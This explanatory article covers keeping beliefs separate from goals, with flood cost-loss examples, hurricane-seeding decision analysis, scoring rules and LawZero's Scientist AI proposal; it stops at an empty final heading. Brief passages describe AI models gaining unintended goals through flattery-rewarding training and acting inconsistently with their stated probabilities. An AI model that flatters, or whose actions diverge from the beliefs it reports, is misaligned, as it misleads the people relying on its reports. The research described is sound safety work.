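# Keeping an AI's beliefs separate from its goals

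## What it means to separate beliefs from goals

Separating beliefs from goals means designing a decision-making system, such as a group of people or a computer program, so that what it believes does not depend on what it is trying to achieve. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard account, in which an agent's beliefs and desires together determine what it does. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have adopted the idea because they want to rely on a system's predictions even when they are unsure of its goals.

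A belief, in this setting, is a probability that a person or system assigns to a statement about the world. A utility is a number for how much someone wants an outcome, and it lets them weigh outcomes against one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) breaks the usual theory into a probability function, a utility function and a rule for combining them. The rule ranks each act by its expected utility:

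EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Each p is the probability of one way the world might turn out, and each u is the utility of the act's outcome in that case.

### The flood and the barrier

A town has a 0.3 probability of a flood next spring, and a flood would cost it 100. A barrier that stops the water completely would cost 20. Without the barrier, the town's expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is more than 20, so the town should build it.

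| Probability of flood | Loss from a flood | Expected loss without barrier | Cost of barrier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Build |
| 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 20 | Do not build |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | Do not build |

In the second row, the town has moved its archive uphill and has less to lose, so its choice flips even though its belief stays at 0.3. In the third row, the loss is the same as in the first, but the choice flips because a dry winter has made a flood less likely. Weather forecasters call this set-up the cost-loss model. In the version in *Predictability and economic value*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, protection costs C, an unprotected event costs L, and the user keeps the total expense down by protecting whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L. The town's threshold is 0.2 when the loss is 100 and 0.4 when it is 50, so a belief of 0.3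 justifies protection only in the first case.

The 100 and the 20 can measure utility instead of money, on a scale where "no flood, no barrier" is 0 and "flood, no barrier" is −100. If the town would be equally content to pay for the barrier or to accept a 0.2 chance of the flood without it, paying for the barrier has a utility of −20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this method to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so doubling every utility in the example would not change any decision.

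A system that stored only the word "build" cannot recompute its decision when someone reports that a flood would now cost 50. Storing only the product, 30, helps little. It could have come from 0.3 × 100, in which case the town should now stop building, or from 0.6 × 50, in which case nothing has changed and the town should keep building. Someone could resolve this by telling the system that the loss used to be 100, but that means resupplying a number the system had discarded.

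Whether 0.3 was a good belief is a separate question, and one dry spring is not enough to answer it. The usual check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over the many occasions when a forecaster says 30%, floods should follow about 30% of the time. Calibration alone is a fairly weak test. A forecaster who knows only the long-run rate and repeats it every year will pass, even though the forecasts don't help anyone tell a dangerous spring from a safe one. But anyone can run the test without knowing what a flood would cost or who would pay.

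### World models and planners

AI researchers make the same division between a world model and an objective. The world model predicts what will happen, including the effects of an action. The objective is what someone has built or trained the system to bring about, expressed as a utility, a reward or a cost. A planner searches for actions that the world model predicts will score well on the objective.

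*Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) defines these precisely. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly. Its world model consists of a rule for which states produce which observations and a rule T(next state | state, action) for how actions change the state. Its belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states, which it updates by Bayes's rule as observations arrive. Suppose the town's river gauge reads high before 80% of floods and before 20% of the springs that stay dry. After a high reading, the probability of a flood rises from 0.3 to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.63. The planner uses the loss only after this calculation, when it multiplies 0.63 by 50, gets about 32, and builds after all.

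*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative. A descriptive part approximates how things go, and we can fault it by showing that they went otherwise. A normative part chooses actions by how well they serve an objective ("normative" here implies nothing about morals). Weather data can't show that the town was wrong to value its archive at 50.

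Beliefs and goals play different roles, but they can have the same mathematical form. Levine also sets out a view from theoretical neuroscience on which a goal is itself a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive. A creature that assigns almost all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, and puts on a coat. Any bounded utility over observations can be written this way, as the logarithm of a probability plus a constant. So if a file gives "dry streets" a probability of 0.99, the number alone doesn't show whether it is a forecast or a wish. That depends on how the system uses it, a difference philosophers call direction of fit. According to the summary on PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* page, a belief has the function of representing the world accurately, while a desire has the function of getting the world to fit it. When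 the streets flood, a well-functioning system revises a forecast of dry streets, but responds to a wish for them by fetching sandbags.

A system can also fill two roles without having a separate part for each. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory points out in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that engineers can decode a single internal model into images, predicted states or proposed actions, depending on how they query it.

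### Three senses of separation

People who say that a system keeps its beliefs and goals apart may mean any of three things.

- **Structural separation:** different parts hold the beliefs and the objective, so that an engineer can replace either alone.
- **Independence:** changing the objective does not change the beliefs.
- **Identifiability:** an observer can work out from the available evidence which part of a choice came from belief and which from utility.

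A program can easily have structural separation and identifiability without independence. Suppose a flood program keeps its probability in one file and the town's losses in another. An engineer can overwrite either file by hand, so the program has structural separation. But to be safe, the forecasting code reads the loss file and raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.5 whenever the loss is 100 or more. The program therefore lacks independence, because its probability depends on the loss. If a barrier costs 20, the town builds it either way and nobody notices the error. If the barrier costs 40, the program computes an expected loss of 50 and builds, although the correct expected loss is 30 and the town would have saved money by not building. The program has counted the size of the loss twice, once in raising the probability and again in computing the expected loss. It still has identifiability,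 because an auditor who can open both files and read the code can see how it reached its decision.

A second town uses a printed table. Its rows are possible losses, its columns are possible barrier costs, and each cell contains "build" or "do not build". An engineer worked out every cell from a probability of 0.3 and then lost her notes. The table lacks structural separation, because no part of it holds the belief and changing the belief would mean reprinting the whole sheet. It still has independence, because every answer fits 0.3 whatever loss the user looks up. An observer who knows that the table is meant to keep expense down can also recover the probability from the answers. In the column for a barrier costing 20, they switch to "build" at a loss of about 67, and 20/67 is about 0.3. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that extends this method to a wide class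 of agents whose utility is known and which choose well under many changes to their surroundings.

A third town's two files and code are clean, but they are kept in a locked room, and outsiders see only one barrier. They cannot tell a 0.3 chance of losing 100 from a 0.6 chance of losing 50 or a 0.03 chance of losing 1,000, because the expected loss is 30 in each case. This system has structural separation and independence but not identifiability. Watching for longer is of limited help because, as Levine notes, behaviour alone cannot determine both the goal and the world model without further assumptions. Even knowing the goal is not always enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines an AI's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from its internal model, and describes a medical AI whose behaviour so far fits two different internal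 models. The two models favour opposite treatments once a second drug alters the patients' blood pressure.

In real systems, keeping beliefs and goals in separate parts doesn't guarantee that the beliefs are independent of the goals. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) freezes its world models and then trains planners on top of them, so that differences in performance must come from how the planners score and improve imagined futures. While a world model is frozen, changing the objective cannot change its predictions. The paper also describes a way to correct the world model's errors, which is to run the planner in the real environment, collect its failures and train the world model further on them. This probably improves the predictions, but it also lets the objective influence them, because the objective affects where the planner goes and therefore which failures the world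 model learns from.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder to judge because nobody built a separate store of beliefs into them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave medical cases to DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then estimated which relative penalties for false alarms, missed cases and deferrals would best explain the decisions. They needed the probabilities because, as with the locked room, many combinations of beliefs and penalties could lead to the same decision.

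Next they changed the costs and the probabilities one at a time. When the prompt stated new costs, a calculation that changed only the costs predicted the resulting improvement moderately well, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the models had in effect adopted, though that figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had fitted those costs to the same decisions. When the prompt stated the true probabilities instead, a calculation that changed only the probabilities failed, with a correlation of −0.26. Given an explicit probability, the models committed to a diagnosis more often, as if the cost of deferring had risen.

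So a change of belief disturbed the apparent goals. Independence concerns whether a change of goals disturbs beliefs, and the evidence of that effect is milder. When Yamin and colleagues stated a cost function while asking for the probability, they recovered much the same costs. This suggests that the probabilities had not moved far, although they did less well on tests of whether they matched the models' decisions.

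All of this assumes that the stated probability is the belief that drives the choice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) provides a test of that assumption: once an observer knows the agent's belief, the agent's action should give no further information about the truth. If a town's forecaster says 0.3 every year, but the town builds barriers only in years that turn out wet, then whoever orders the barriers is using something other than the 0.3. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that even weaker models behave as though they have degrees of belief, but their actions need not follow from the probability they state and the decision rule in their instructions. The strongest model in that study came closest to following the rule.

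### Why people want it

The plainest reason to separate beliefs from goals is that the same beliefs can then be reused. The town that would lose 100, the farmer who would lose 50 and the museum that would lose 1,000 can all use a forecast of 0.3 and reach different decisions. Chu and colleagues make the same point about AI: different planners can use one world model, but not if planner and model are merged. Engineers also like being able to improve one part without disturbing the rest. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues that separate components keep a fault within known boundaries. He starts from an older design tradition that gave software agents explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Reuse depends mainly on structural separation, but it also requires a forecast that wasn't influenced by the first user's losses.

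Tracing an error to a belief or a goal requires identifiability. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone. With a bad goal, it can deliver a bomb. With a friendly goal and a map that mislabels a highway as the delivery address, it will set a pizza down in traffic. Both drones are dangerous, but the first needs a different goal and the second needs a corrected map. Likewise, if the town skips the barrier and floods, someone should ask whether the 0.3 probability was too low or whether a clerk entered 50 for a loss that was really 100. The forecaster's record can help answer the first question, and the town's accounts can help answer the second. If the town kept only the final decision, it can't tell which number was wrong.

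For AI, the most important reason to separate beliefs from goals is probably that it allows trust between parties with different aims. Suppose the only person who can read a town's river gauge also sells flood barriers. The town can still use his 0.3 probability of a flood, provided he would have given the same number with nothing to sell. His estimate must be independent of his goals, and storing the two in separate files doesn't make them independent. Weather forecasting gives the two roles to different people. In the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* lecture on the subject, the client sets the ratio of cost to loss, and the forecaster's job is to supply accurate probabilities.

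Decision analysts separate beliefs from goals by taking probabilities from experts and utilities from the decision maker. Scientist AI is a proposal to train a predictor that has no preferences. Builders of planning agents put the world model and the objective in separate modules. Other researchers mix beliefs and goals on purpose. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) cites work that requires a model to be accurate only where values depend on it. Some argue that full separation is impossible, either because choices cannot reveal beliefs apart from utilities or because weighing evidence already requires values. Researchers dispute the evidence on how a stake in the outcome affects the probabilities people state, how training for rewards affects a language model's reports, and what happens when a forecast changes the thing it forecasts.

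## Decision analysis: probabilities from experts, utilities from the decision maker

Decision analysis uses an explicit expected-utility calculation to work through a hard choice, usually for a government or a company. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, named the field in the 1960s. Its practitioners keep beliefs separate from goals by getting probabilities from experts and utilities from the decision maker. This method has the longest record of any attempt at such separation, and has probably worked the best.

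An analysis usually goes through five steps:

1. **Frame the decision.** The analyst and the decision maker settle which actions are open, which uncertainties matter and which consequences count.
2. **Take probabilities from experts.** One method uses a wheel with an adjustable coloured sector. The expert chooses between a prize if a flood comes and the same prize if a spinner lands on the colour. The analyst resizes the sector until the expert doesn't mind which bet she gets. If it then covers 30% of the wheel, her probability is 0.3.
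3. **Take utilities from the decision maker**, through trade-offs like the one that gave the town's flood barrier a utility of −20.
4. **Combine them** by computing the expected utility of each action.
5. **Test sensitivity.** The analyst changes one input at a time to see when the choice flips.

The separation is useful in the last step. Suppose the town should build its barrier at any flood probability above 0.2, and two hydrologists estimate the probability at 0.3 and 0.5. They don't need to settle their disagreement for this decision, because both estimates are above the threshold. If each had only recommended "build", nobody could have told them that their disagreement didn't affect the decision.

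### The decision to seed a hurricane

In the 1960s the US government tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft. The theory was that the crystals would freeze water in the clouds outside the storm's core, which would release heat there and slow the strongest winds. In August 1969 crews from the programme, Project Stormfury, seeded Hurricane Debbie repeatedly on two days, and the winds fell both times. In the U.S. Navy and NOAA's *Project STORMFURY* (1971), the programme's annual report, its managers called the results very encouraging but by no means conclusive, because a hurricane's winds can change just as much naturally. (NOAA is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.)

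Stormfury's rules allowed crews to seed a hurricane only if it had at most a 10% chance of coming within 50 miles of a populated coast in the next 18 hours. This excluded the storms most worth weakening, and officials had to decide whether to keep the restriction. More experiments would help, but they were expensive. Tribus, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for science, complained in *Physical View of Cloud Seeding* that experimenters were flying about half their missions without seeding, just to get a randomized comparison. He recommended decision analysis as more useful because it took account of costs as well as statistics.

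Howard, James Matheson and Warner North carried out such an analysis with the Stanford Research Institute and published it in *Science* in 1972 as *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes*. They considered a single hurricane about 12 hours from the coast, which would cause $100 million in property damage if its winds held steady. The government could seed it for about $0.25 million or leave it alone.

The analysis needed two kinds of fact. One was how seeding affects the wind. The analysts considered three hypotheses: seeding lowers the maximum wind by 15% on average, has no effect, or raises it by 10%. In light of Hurricane Debbie, they gave the first two a probability of 0.49 each and the third 0.02. They then allowed for natural variation and grouped the results into five possible changes in wind.

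The other fact was how damage depends on wind. In the curve they fitted to past storms, damage rises with roughly the 4.36th power of wind speed, so a wind 16% stronger does nearly twice the damage. Gray (1973) reproduces the curve in *Feasibility of Beneficial Hurricane Modification by Carbon Dust Seeding*.

| Change in maximum wind | Property damage ($ million) | Probability if unseeded | Probability if seeded | Responsibility surcharge if seeded |
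|---|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 335.8 | 0.054 | 0.038 | 50% |
| +16% | 191.1 | 0.206 | 0.143 | 30% |
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.480 | 0.392 | 5% |
| −16% | 46.7 | 0.206 | 0.255 | 0 |
| −34% | 16.3 | 0.054 | 0.172 | 0 |

For the unseeded storm, the expected loss in millions of dollars is:

0.054 × 335.8 + 0.206 × 191.1 + 0.480 × 100.0 + 0.206 × 46.7 + 0.054 × 16.3 ≈ 116

The same sum with the probabilities for a seeded storm comes to 94 million. Counting only property damage, seeding reduces the expected loss by about 22 million, or 19%, before subtracting its small cost. A seeded storm still had an 18% chance of strengthening appreciably before landfall, compared with 26% for an unseeded storm.

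The last column of the table is a value judgment. People regard an untouched hurricane as an act of nature, but if the government seeds a storm and it then strengthens, they will blame the government. *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* (Klima, Morgan and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the 1972 analysis concluded that seeding would place a "great responsibility" on policy makers. Howard, Matheson and North expressed this responsibility as a surcharge, counting each dollar of damage as $1.50 if a seeded storm had strengthened by 32%. With the surcharges and the cost of seeding included, the expected loss from seeding rises to about $111 million, which is still below $116 million but removes most of the advantage. Meteorologists had to supply the 0.038 probability, but their knowledge of storms could not determine the 50% surcharge.

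### Testing the inputs

Howard, Matheson and North reported that when they varied their assumptions, the saving in property damage ranged from 10% to 30%, but the preferred choice stayed the same. Their three hypotheses explain why. The expected damage is about 69 million if seeding works, 116 million if it does nothing, and about 168 million if it backfires. Because the possible gain and loss are nearly equal, seeding is the better choice on property damage alone whenever it is slightly more likely to help than to harm.

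Counting the government's responsibility makes the choice much closer. With the surcharges included, seeding loses its advantage if the probability that it works falls from 0.49 to about 0.41 (keeping the probability of harm at 0.02), so meteorologists can see how accurate their estimate needs to be. Officials can also test how much weight they give to blame. If the government added the same percentage to the damage from every seeded storm that strengthened, and nothing to the rest, the two options would tie at a surcharge of about 54%, and officials who would set it higher should leave the storm alone.

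The choice also depends on how steeply damage rises with wind speed. Gray noted that another research team, looking only at storm surge (the sea water a hurricane pushes ashore), had found a roughly linear relation between surge height and wind, but Gray thought the steeper curve better described total damage. If damage were proportional to wind speed, seeding would save only about 6 million before its own cost, and the surcharges would make it the worse choice.

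Later evidence went against seeding, and the 0.49 turned out to be much too high. According to NOAA, crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and the winds fell by 10% to 30% on four of those days. But the changes would probably have happened anyway. Inside Climate News' *Can Hurricanes Be Tamed?* traces this finding to the hurricane researcher Hugh Willoughby and credits his paper with ending Stormfury, which closed in 1983.

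An analyst can correct this error without reconsidering the question of responsibility. With the probability of "no effect" set to 1, seeding wastes $0.25 million and leaves expected property damage at $116 million. Adding the same surcharges brings the total to about $140 million, because the government would take the blame for storms it had not altered.

Wishful thinking could still affect the probabilities after the roles were separated. The people who knew most about seeding hurricanes had spent years trying to make it work, and according to the Navy and NOAA's report, optimism after Debbie brought the project a higher official status and more money. That doesn't show that anyone skewed the 0.49, which might have been a fair reading of two good days. But decision analysts look for motivational bias in situations like this, where how much people want or fear an outcome can distort their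 judgment.

### Values in the framing

Bernard Power, Robert Kates and Hilding Sundqvist wrote letters to *Science* about the analysis in 1973, and Howard, Matheson and North replied in print. Another criticism at the time, in Resources' *Hurricane Modification*, was that the prospect of weaker hurricanes could encourage more building on dangerous coasts. That can be true even if every number in the table is right, because the analysis covered one storm and the buildings already in its path. It didn't count houses that people might build years later because they expected seeding to protect them.

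Choosing property damage as the measure is also a value judgment, even if the dollar figures are all accurate. Klima and colleagues give an example from their study of Florida. Tie-downs, which anchor manufactured homes to the ground, are cheap and cost-effective, but they do little to reduce total damage because the homes aren't worth much. A table of dollar losses therefore gives little weight to protecting the people who live in them.

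These problems arise in the first step of the procedure, where it offers the least protection. Once the decision maker and the experts have agreed on what to count, they can divide the remaining questions fairly cleanly. But if an expert chooses what to count for the decision maker, the expert has already made part of the decision. The usual remedy is to show the decision maker what the frame leaves out and let them change the frame. In the hurricane case, they could add a column for deaths, or compare policies over thirty years rather than actions over twelve hours.

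Klima and colleagues also made good use of the division. They studied floating pumps that would bring up cold water to weaken an approaching hurricane, at an estimated cost of $400 million to $700 million per storm. They assumed the pumps would work as advertised and asked whether they would be worth buying, simulating 27 versions of a storm like Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992. They found that pumps could reduce net losses from an intense storm more than strengthening buildings would. But pumps may be in the wrong place if the storm turns, a problem that shutters and stronger roofs don't have.

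### Choosing a waste site with the public

Officials were the decision makers in the hurricane case, but the same procedure can also draw on the values of many people. *Multiattribute utility analysis as a framework for public participation* (1997) describes an exercise in which members of the public and others with an interest in the outcome had to select a site for a hazardous waste facility. The choice depended on complicated science that most participants could not judge for themselves.

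Multiattribute utility analysis scores each option on several criteria, gives each criterion a weight and adds up the results:

U(site) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the site's score on one criterion, and each w is the weight of that criterion. Suppose site A scores 90 for cost and 40 for protecting groundwater, while site B scores 50 and 80. Someone who gives cost a weight of 0.7 and groundwater 0.3 will prefer A, by 75 to 59. Someone who uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6 will prefer B, by 68 to 60. By doing this arithmetic, the two people can see that they can agree on every technical fact and still want different sites.

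In the siting exercise, technical specialists explained the likely consequences of each choice, and the participants judged how much those consequences mattered. The paper calls this separation the key to the exercise's success. It let participants be heard without mastering hydrology, and specialists did not have to defend a view about what the public should care about.

The factual questions have to come first, though. Participants cannot sensibly say how much weight groundwater deserves until they know whether the worst site would spoil a well for a week or for a century. The answers to the factual questions need not depend on the participants' values.

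The evidence from this exercise is encouraging but limited. The account comes from a decision-analysis firm and two national laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos, and a single exercise can't show that ordinary argument would have led to a worse site or a quarrel. The method has gone less well elsewhere, notably in the US government's 1986 comparison of sites for nuclear waste.

### Paying for honest probabilities

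The procedure so far assumes that experts report the probabilities they believe. But a consultant who believes 0.8 may say 0.95 to sound more decisive, or 0.6 to be safer. Decision theorists address this with proper scoring rules, which are payment or grading formulas that give experts the best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe.

The best-known example is the quadratic rule. The expert reports a probability r. She then receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not, in whatever unit of money the analyst has chosen. If her real belief is p, her expected payment works out as:

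p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on her report. It is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between her report and her belief, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The table shows how well she can expect to do if her belief is 0.8.

| Report | Payment if it happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment | Expected square root of payment |
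|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.866 |
| 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.836 | 0.907 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.840 | 0.904 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

A risk-neutral expert, who cares only about the average payment, reports 0.8. But most people dislike risk and would accept a slightly lower average payment to avoid a bad result. One way to represent this is to make utility the square root of the payment, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The last column shows that an expert with this utility does better by reporting about 0.74. She receives 0.03 less if the event happens and 0.09 more if it doesn't, which works as a kind of insurance. She still believes the probability is 0.8, but her report also reflects her dislike of risk.

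Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy studied this effect in 1970. As *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* recounts, they showed that, for certain utility functions, people who like risk report probabilities more extreme than their beliefs, while cautious people report less extreme ones. The article also considers people who don't take probabilities at face value and may, for instance, treat a 1% chance as if it were much larger. According to the article, they report these distorted weights instead of their beliefs, but an analyst who knows the pattern of distortion can work backwards to the beliefs.

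An analyst can correct for caution in the same way, by calculating that an expert with square-root utility who reports 0.74 actually believes 0.8. But the analyst must know the expert's utility to do this. *Elicitation of Subjective Probability Distributions and Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, a University of Minnesota working paper, presents a general scoring procedure for eliciting someone's probabilities, then reverses the roles of probability and utility. An analyst can use either quantity to measure the other, provided the analyst has some independent knowledge of the first.

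### Experts with a stake in the event

The expert in these examples cared about the event only because of the payment, but many real experts have more at stake. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, a 1988 article by Joseph Kadane and Winkler that was later included in a book by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), analyses their position. It compares three ways of eliciting a probability: lotteries like the coloured wheel, scoring rules, and promissory notes, where the expert names a price for a note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens.

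| Expert's utility for money | Other stake in the event? | Lottery | Scoring rule or promissory note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Yes or no | True belief | True belief |
| Curved | No | True belief | Can be distorted, but approaches the true belief as payments shrink |
| Curved | Yes | Can be distorted | Can be distorted |

In the middle row, the expert with square-root utility already has savings of 100 times the largest possible payment, and the quadratic rule leads her to report 0.7995 instead of 0.74. The procedure works almost perfectly when payments are small and the expert is disinterested.

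The bottom row is more troubling. Suppose a hydrologist believes that the probability of a flood is 0.3, and he owns a house by the river. He will have $100,000 if the spring is dry but only $36,000 if it floods, and his utility is the square root of his wealth. An extra dollar is worth more to him after a flood, in the ratio of 1/12 to 1/20, because he is poorer. He therefore values a bet that pays a small prize if it floods at 0.3 × 1/12 = 0.025 per dollar of prize. A spinner that always won would be worth 0.3 × 1/12 + 0.7 × 1/20 = 0.06 per dollar. He is indifferent between the two bets when the coloured sector covers 0.025/0.06 of the wheel, so the analyst records his probability of a flood as 0.42 instead of 0.3.

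He hasn't lied or fooled himself, but he prefers a bet that pays when he most needs the money. Making the prize smaller doesn't help, because the distortion comes from his house. Someone who gains from floods would distort the number in the opposite direction. A barrier seller with the same belief and the same wealth in a dry spring, but $196,000 after a flood, would report about 0.23 if the report affected only his prize. If the town will also use it to decide whether to buy a barrier, he has a second reason to distort the number, this time upwards, and the analyst has no simple way to tell what the net effect will be.

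Kadane and colleagues report particularly extreme results in an example with a market at equilibrium. The reasoning is roughly that if the hydrologist can bet freely on floods, he will keep buying or selling until another small bet at the market price isn't worth making. The analyst's small bet is then worth exactly the market price to him, so he reports that price. A neighbour with quite different beliefs who has finished trading in the same market will report the same price. Their own probabilities are reflected in the sizes of the bets they already hold, which the analyst can't see.

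### Payment in lottery tickets

To keep an expert's caution about money from distorting her report, the analyst can award the score as a chance of winning one fixed prize instead of paying it in dollars. An expert who reports 0.8 gets a ticket with a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and a 36% chance if it does not. Because she can only win or not win, there is no middling payment to aim for, and if she prefers winning, she will want the largest overall chance of it. If she believes 0.8, an honest report gives her an 84% chance. The report of 0.74 that suited the cautious expert would now lower her chance to 83.6% and gain her nothing. Experimental economists call one version of this method the binarized scoring rule, and Healy's *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture slides updated in March 2026, lists it among the methods now available.

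The tickets do not remove the effect of other stakes. The hydrologist by the river still values the prize more after a flood, so he will choose the report that gives him a better ticket if there is a flood. With a small prize he reports 0.42, just as he did with the wheel. The distortion can also arise without any change in his wealth if the prize itself is worth more to him in one state than in another. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility.

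The method also requires the person being paid to combine two layers of chance, the event and then the ticket, and see that honesty gives her the best odds overall. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). They found that people reported less truthfully when they had information about the binarized rule's incentives, and that the errors tended towards the middle of the scale. A formula that rewards honesty in theory may therefore work less well than simply asking for a best estimate.

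The simplest protection is to choose experts who satisfy what Kadane and colleagues call the no-stakes condition, which means that nothing else the expert cares about depends on the event. The town could consult a hydrologist who lives on a hill, as long as she doesn't sell barriers or bet on floods. However, the people who know a river best often live beside it, so they have a stake in whether it floods.

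## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no preferences

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would estimate how likely statements on any subject are to be true and would have no preference about what happens next. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, leads the work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal.

Bengio and colleagues set out the design in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, summarise that version as a world model that forms theories, combined with an inference engine that answers questions and states its uncertainty. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argued mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training such a system is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

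Bengio and colleagues are concerned about implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Companies usually train a language model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues think both steps can instil goals, since human writers have goals and flattery can win approval. They would prefer a predictor that resembles the laws of physics, which can be used to predict where an apple will fall but contain no preference about where it lands.

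*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, breaks agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: the actions open to a system, its preference for some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. LawZero wants a system with high intelligence, few available actions and almost no preference. By this account, a classifier trained in the ordinary way has no preference, but one trained with double weight on one class does. Suppose floods follow 30% of winters like this one, and an engineer doubles the penalty for errors in flood years. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, the classifier now scores best by reporting (2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7), or about 0.46, rather than 0.3, because the weighting builds the engineer's dislike of floods into the forecast.

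### Separating facts from claims

Before training, software would convert all the raw text into two kinds of records. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Bengio and colleagues call this conversion contextualization. (Bengio called it "truthification" in an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025).) One of their examples is a claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim itself is false.

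Whether a claim is true then becomes a latent variable, which the system never observes directly and has to infer. Suppose the barrier seller's website warns of a flood next spring. He posts the warning before 90% of floods, but also before 80% of dry springs, because warnings sell barriers. By Bayes's rule, his warning raises the probability of a flood from 0.3 to only about 0.33. The same warning from the hydrologist on the hill, who is as reliable as the town's river gauge, would raise it to 0.63. A thousand websites that copy whatever the seller posts would not change the probability, but they would give a language model trained to continue text a thousand more examples of the warning to imitate.

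Outside mathematics and measurement, nearly every record will be a communication act, so the system might learn to state facts about theorems but not about people's motives. To prevent this, whenever a training record shows that someone claimed x, the possible explanations must include "x is true". The system then has to give x itself a probability. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the verified facts are needed mainly to teach the system the syntax for facts. People can then use that syntax to ask about psychology or politics.

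Latent statements may not keep their intended meaning. When asked in 2025 which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio pointed to this risk. If "the minister intends to resign" came to mean "people say that the minister intends to resign", users would get the probability that people say it, not the probability that it's true. Bengio and colleagues propose testing for this with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they attribute a claim to someone, and with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

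### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component is a neural network called the Predictor. It receives a statement y and some context x, and it returns a probability, Q(y | x). In one of LawZero's examples, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability an ideal reasoner would reach from the same evidence:

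Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the dataset of n records, and P₀ is the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours explanations with short descriptions.

The training objective, J(Q), measures how far the Predictor is from the posterior, and is zero only when the two agree on every query. It therefore resembles a proper scoring rule, except that the Predictor's score depends on a dataset that engineers fixed before training began, so nothing that happens afterwards can raise it. By contrast, a hydrologist whose fee depends on next spring's weather has an interest, however small, in what that weather turns out to be.

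Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, but not on how anyone values the effects of those answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, and the error they most want to avoid is unjustified confidence, such as giving a probability of 0.96 when the posterior is 0.85. They prove that such cases become rare with enough training, but the proof assumes much of what an engineer would want to know, which is whether the Predictor converges on the posterior for the questions people actually ask.

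For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. To estimate the chance of a flood, the Explainer might propose "there is more snow than usual in the hills". If the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.4, and puts the chance of a flood at 0.6 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, the answer is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. A user can read the intermediate steps and dispute them.

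Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer, which they call a generator, doesn't have to be neutral. They compare it to an untrusted prover whose work a trusted verifier checks. The comparison is sound if the Predictor's probabilities are consistent, because then every choice of intermediate statements gives the same probability, 0.30. A real network won't be perfectly consistent, so misleading statements could shift the answer. The training objective penalises inconsistency, which should reduce the problem but probably won't eliminate it.

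### When the system withholds an answer

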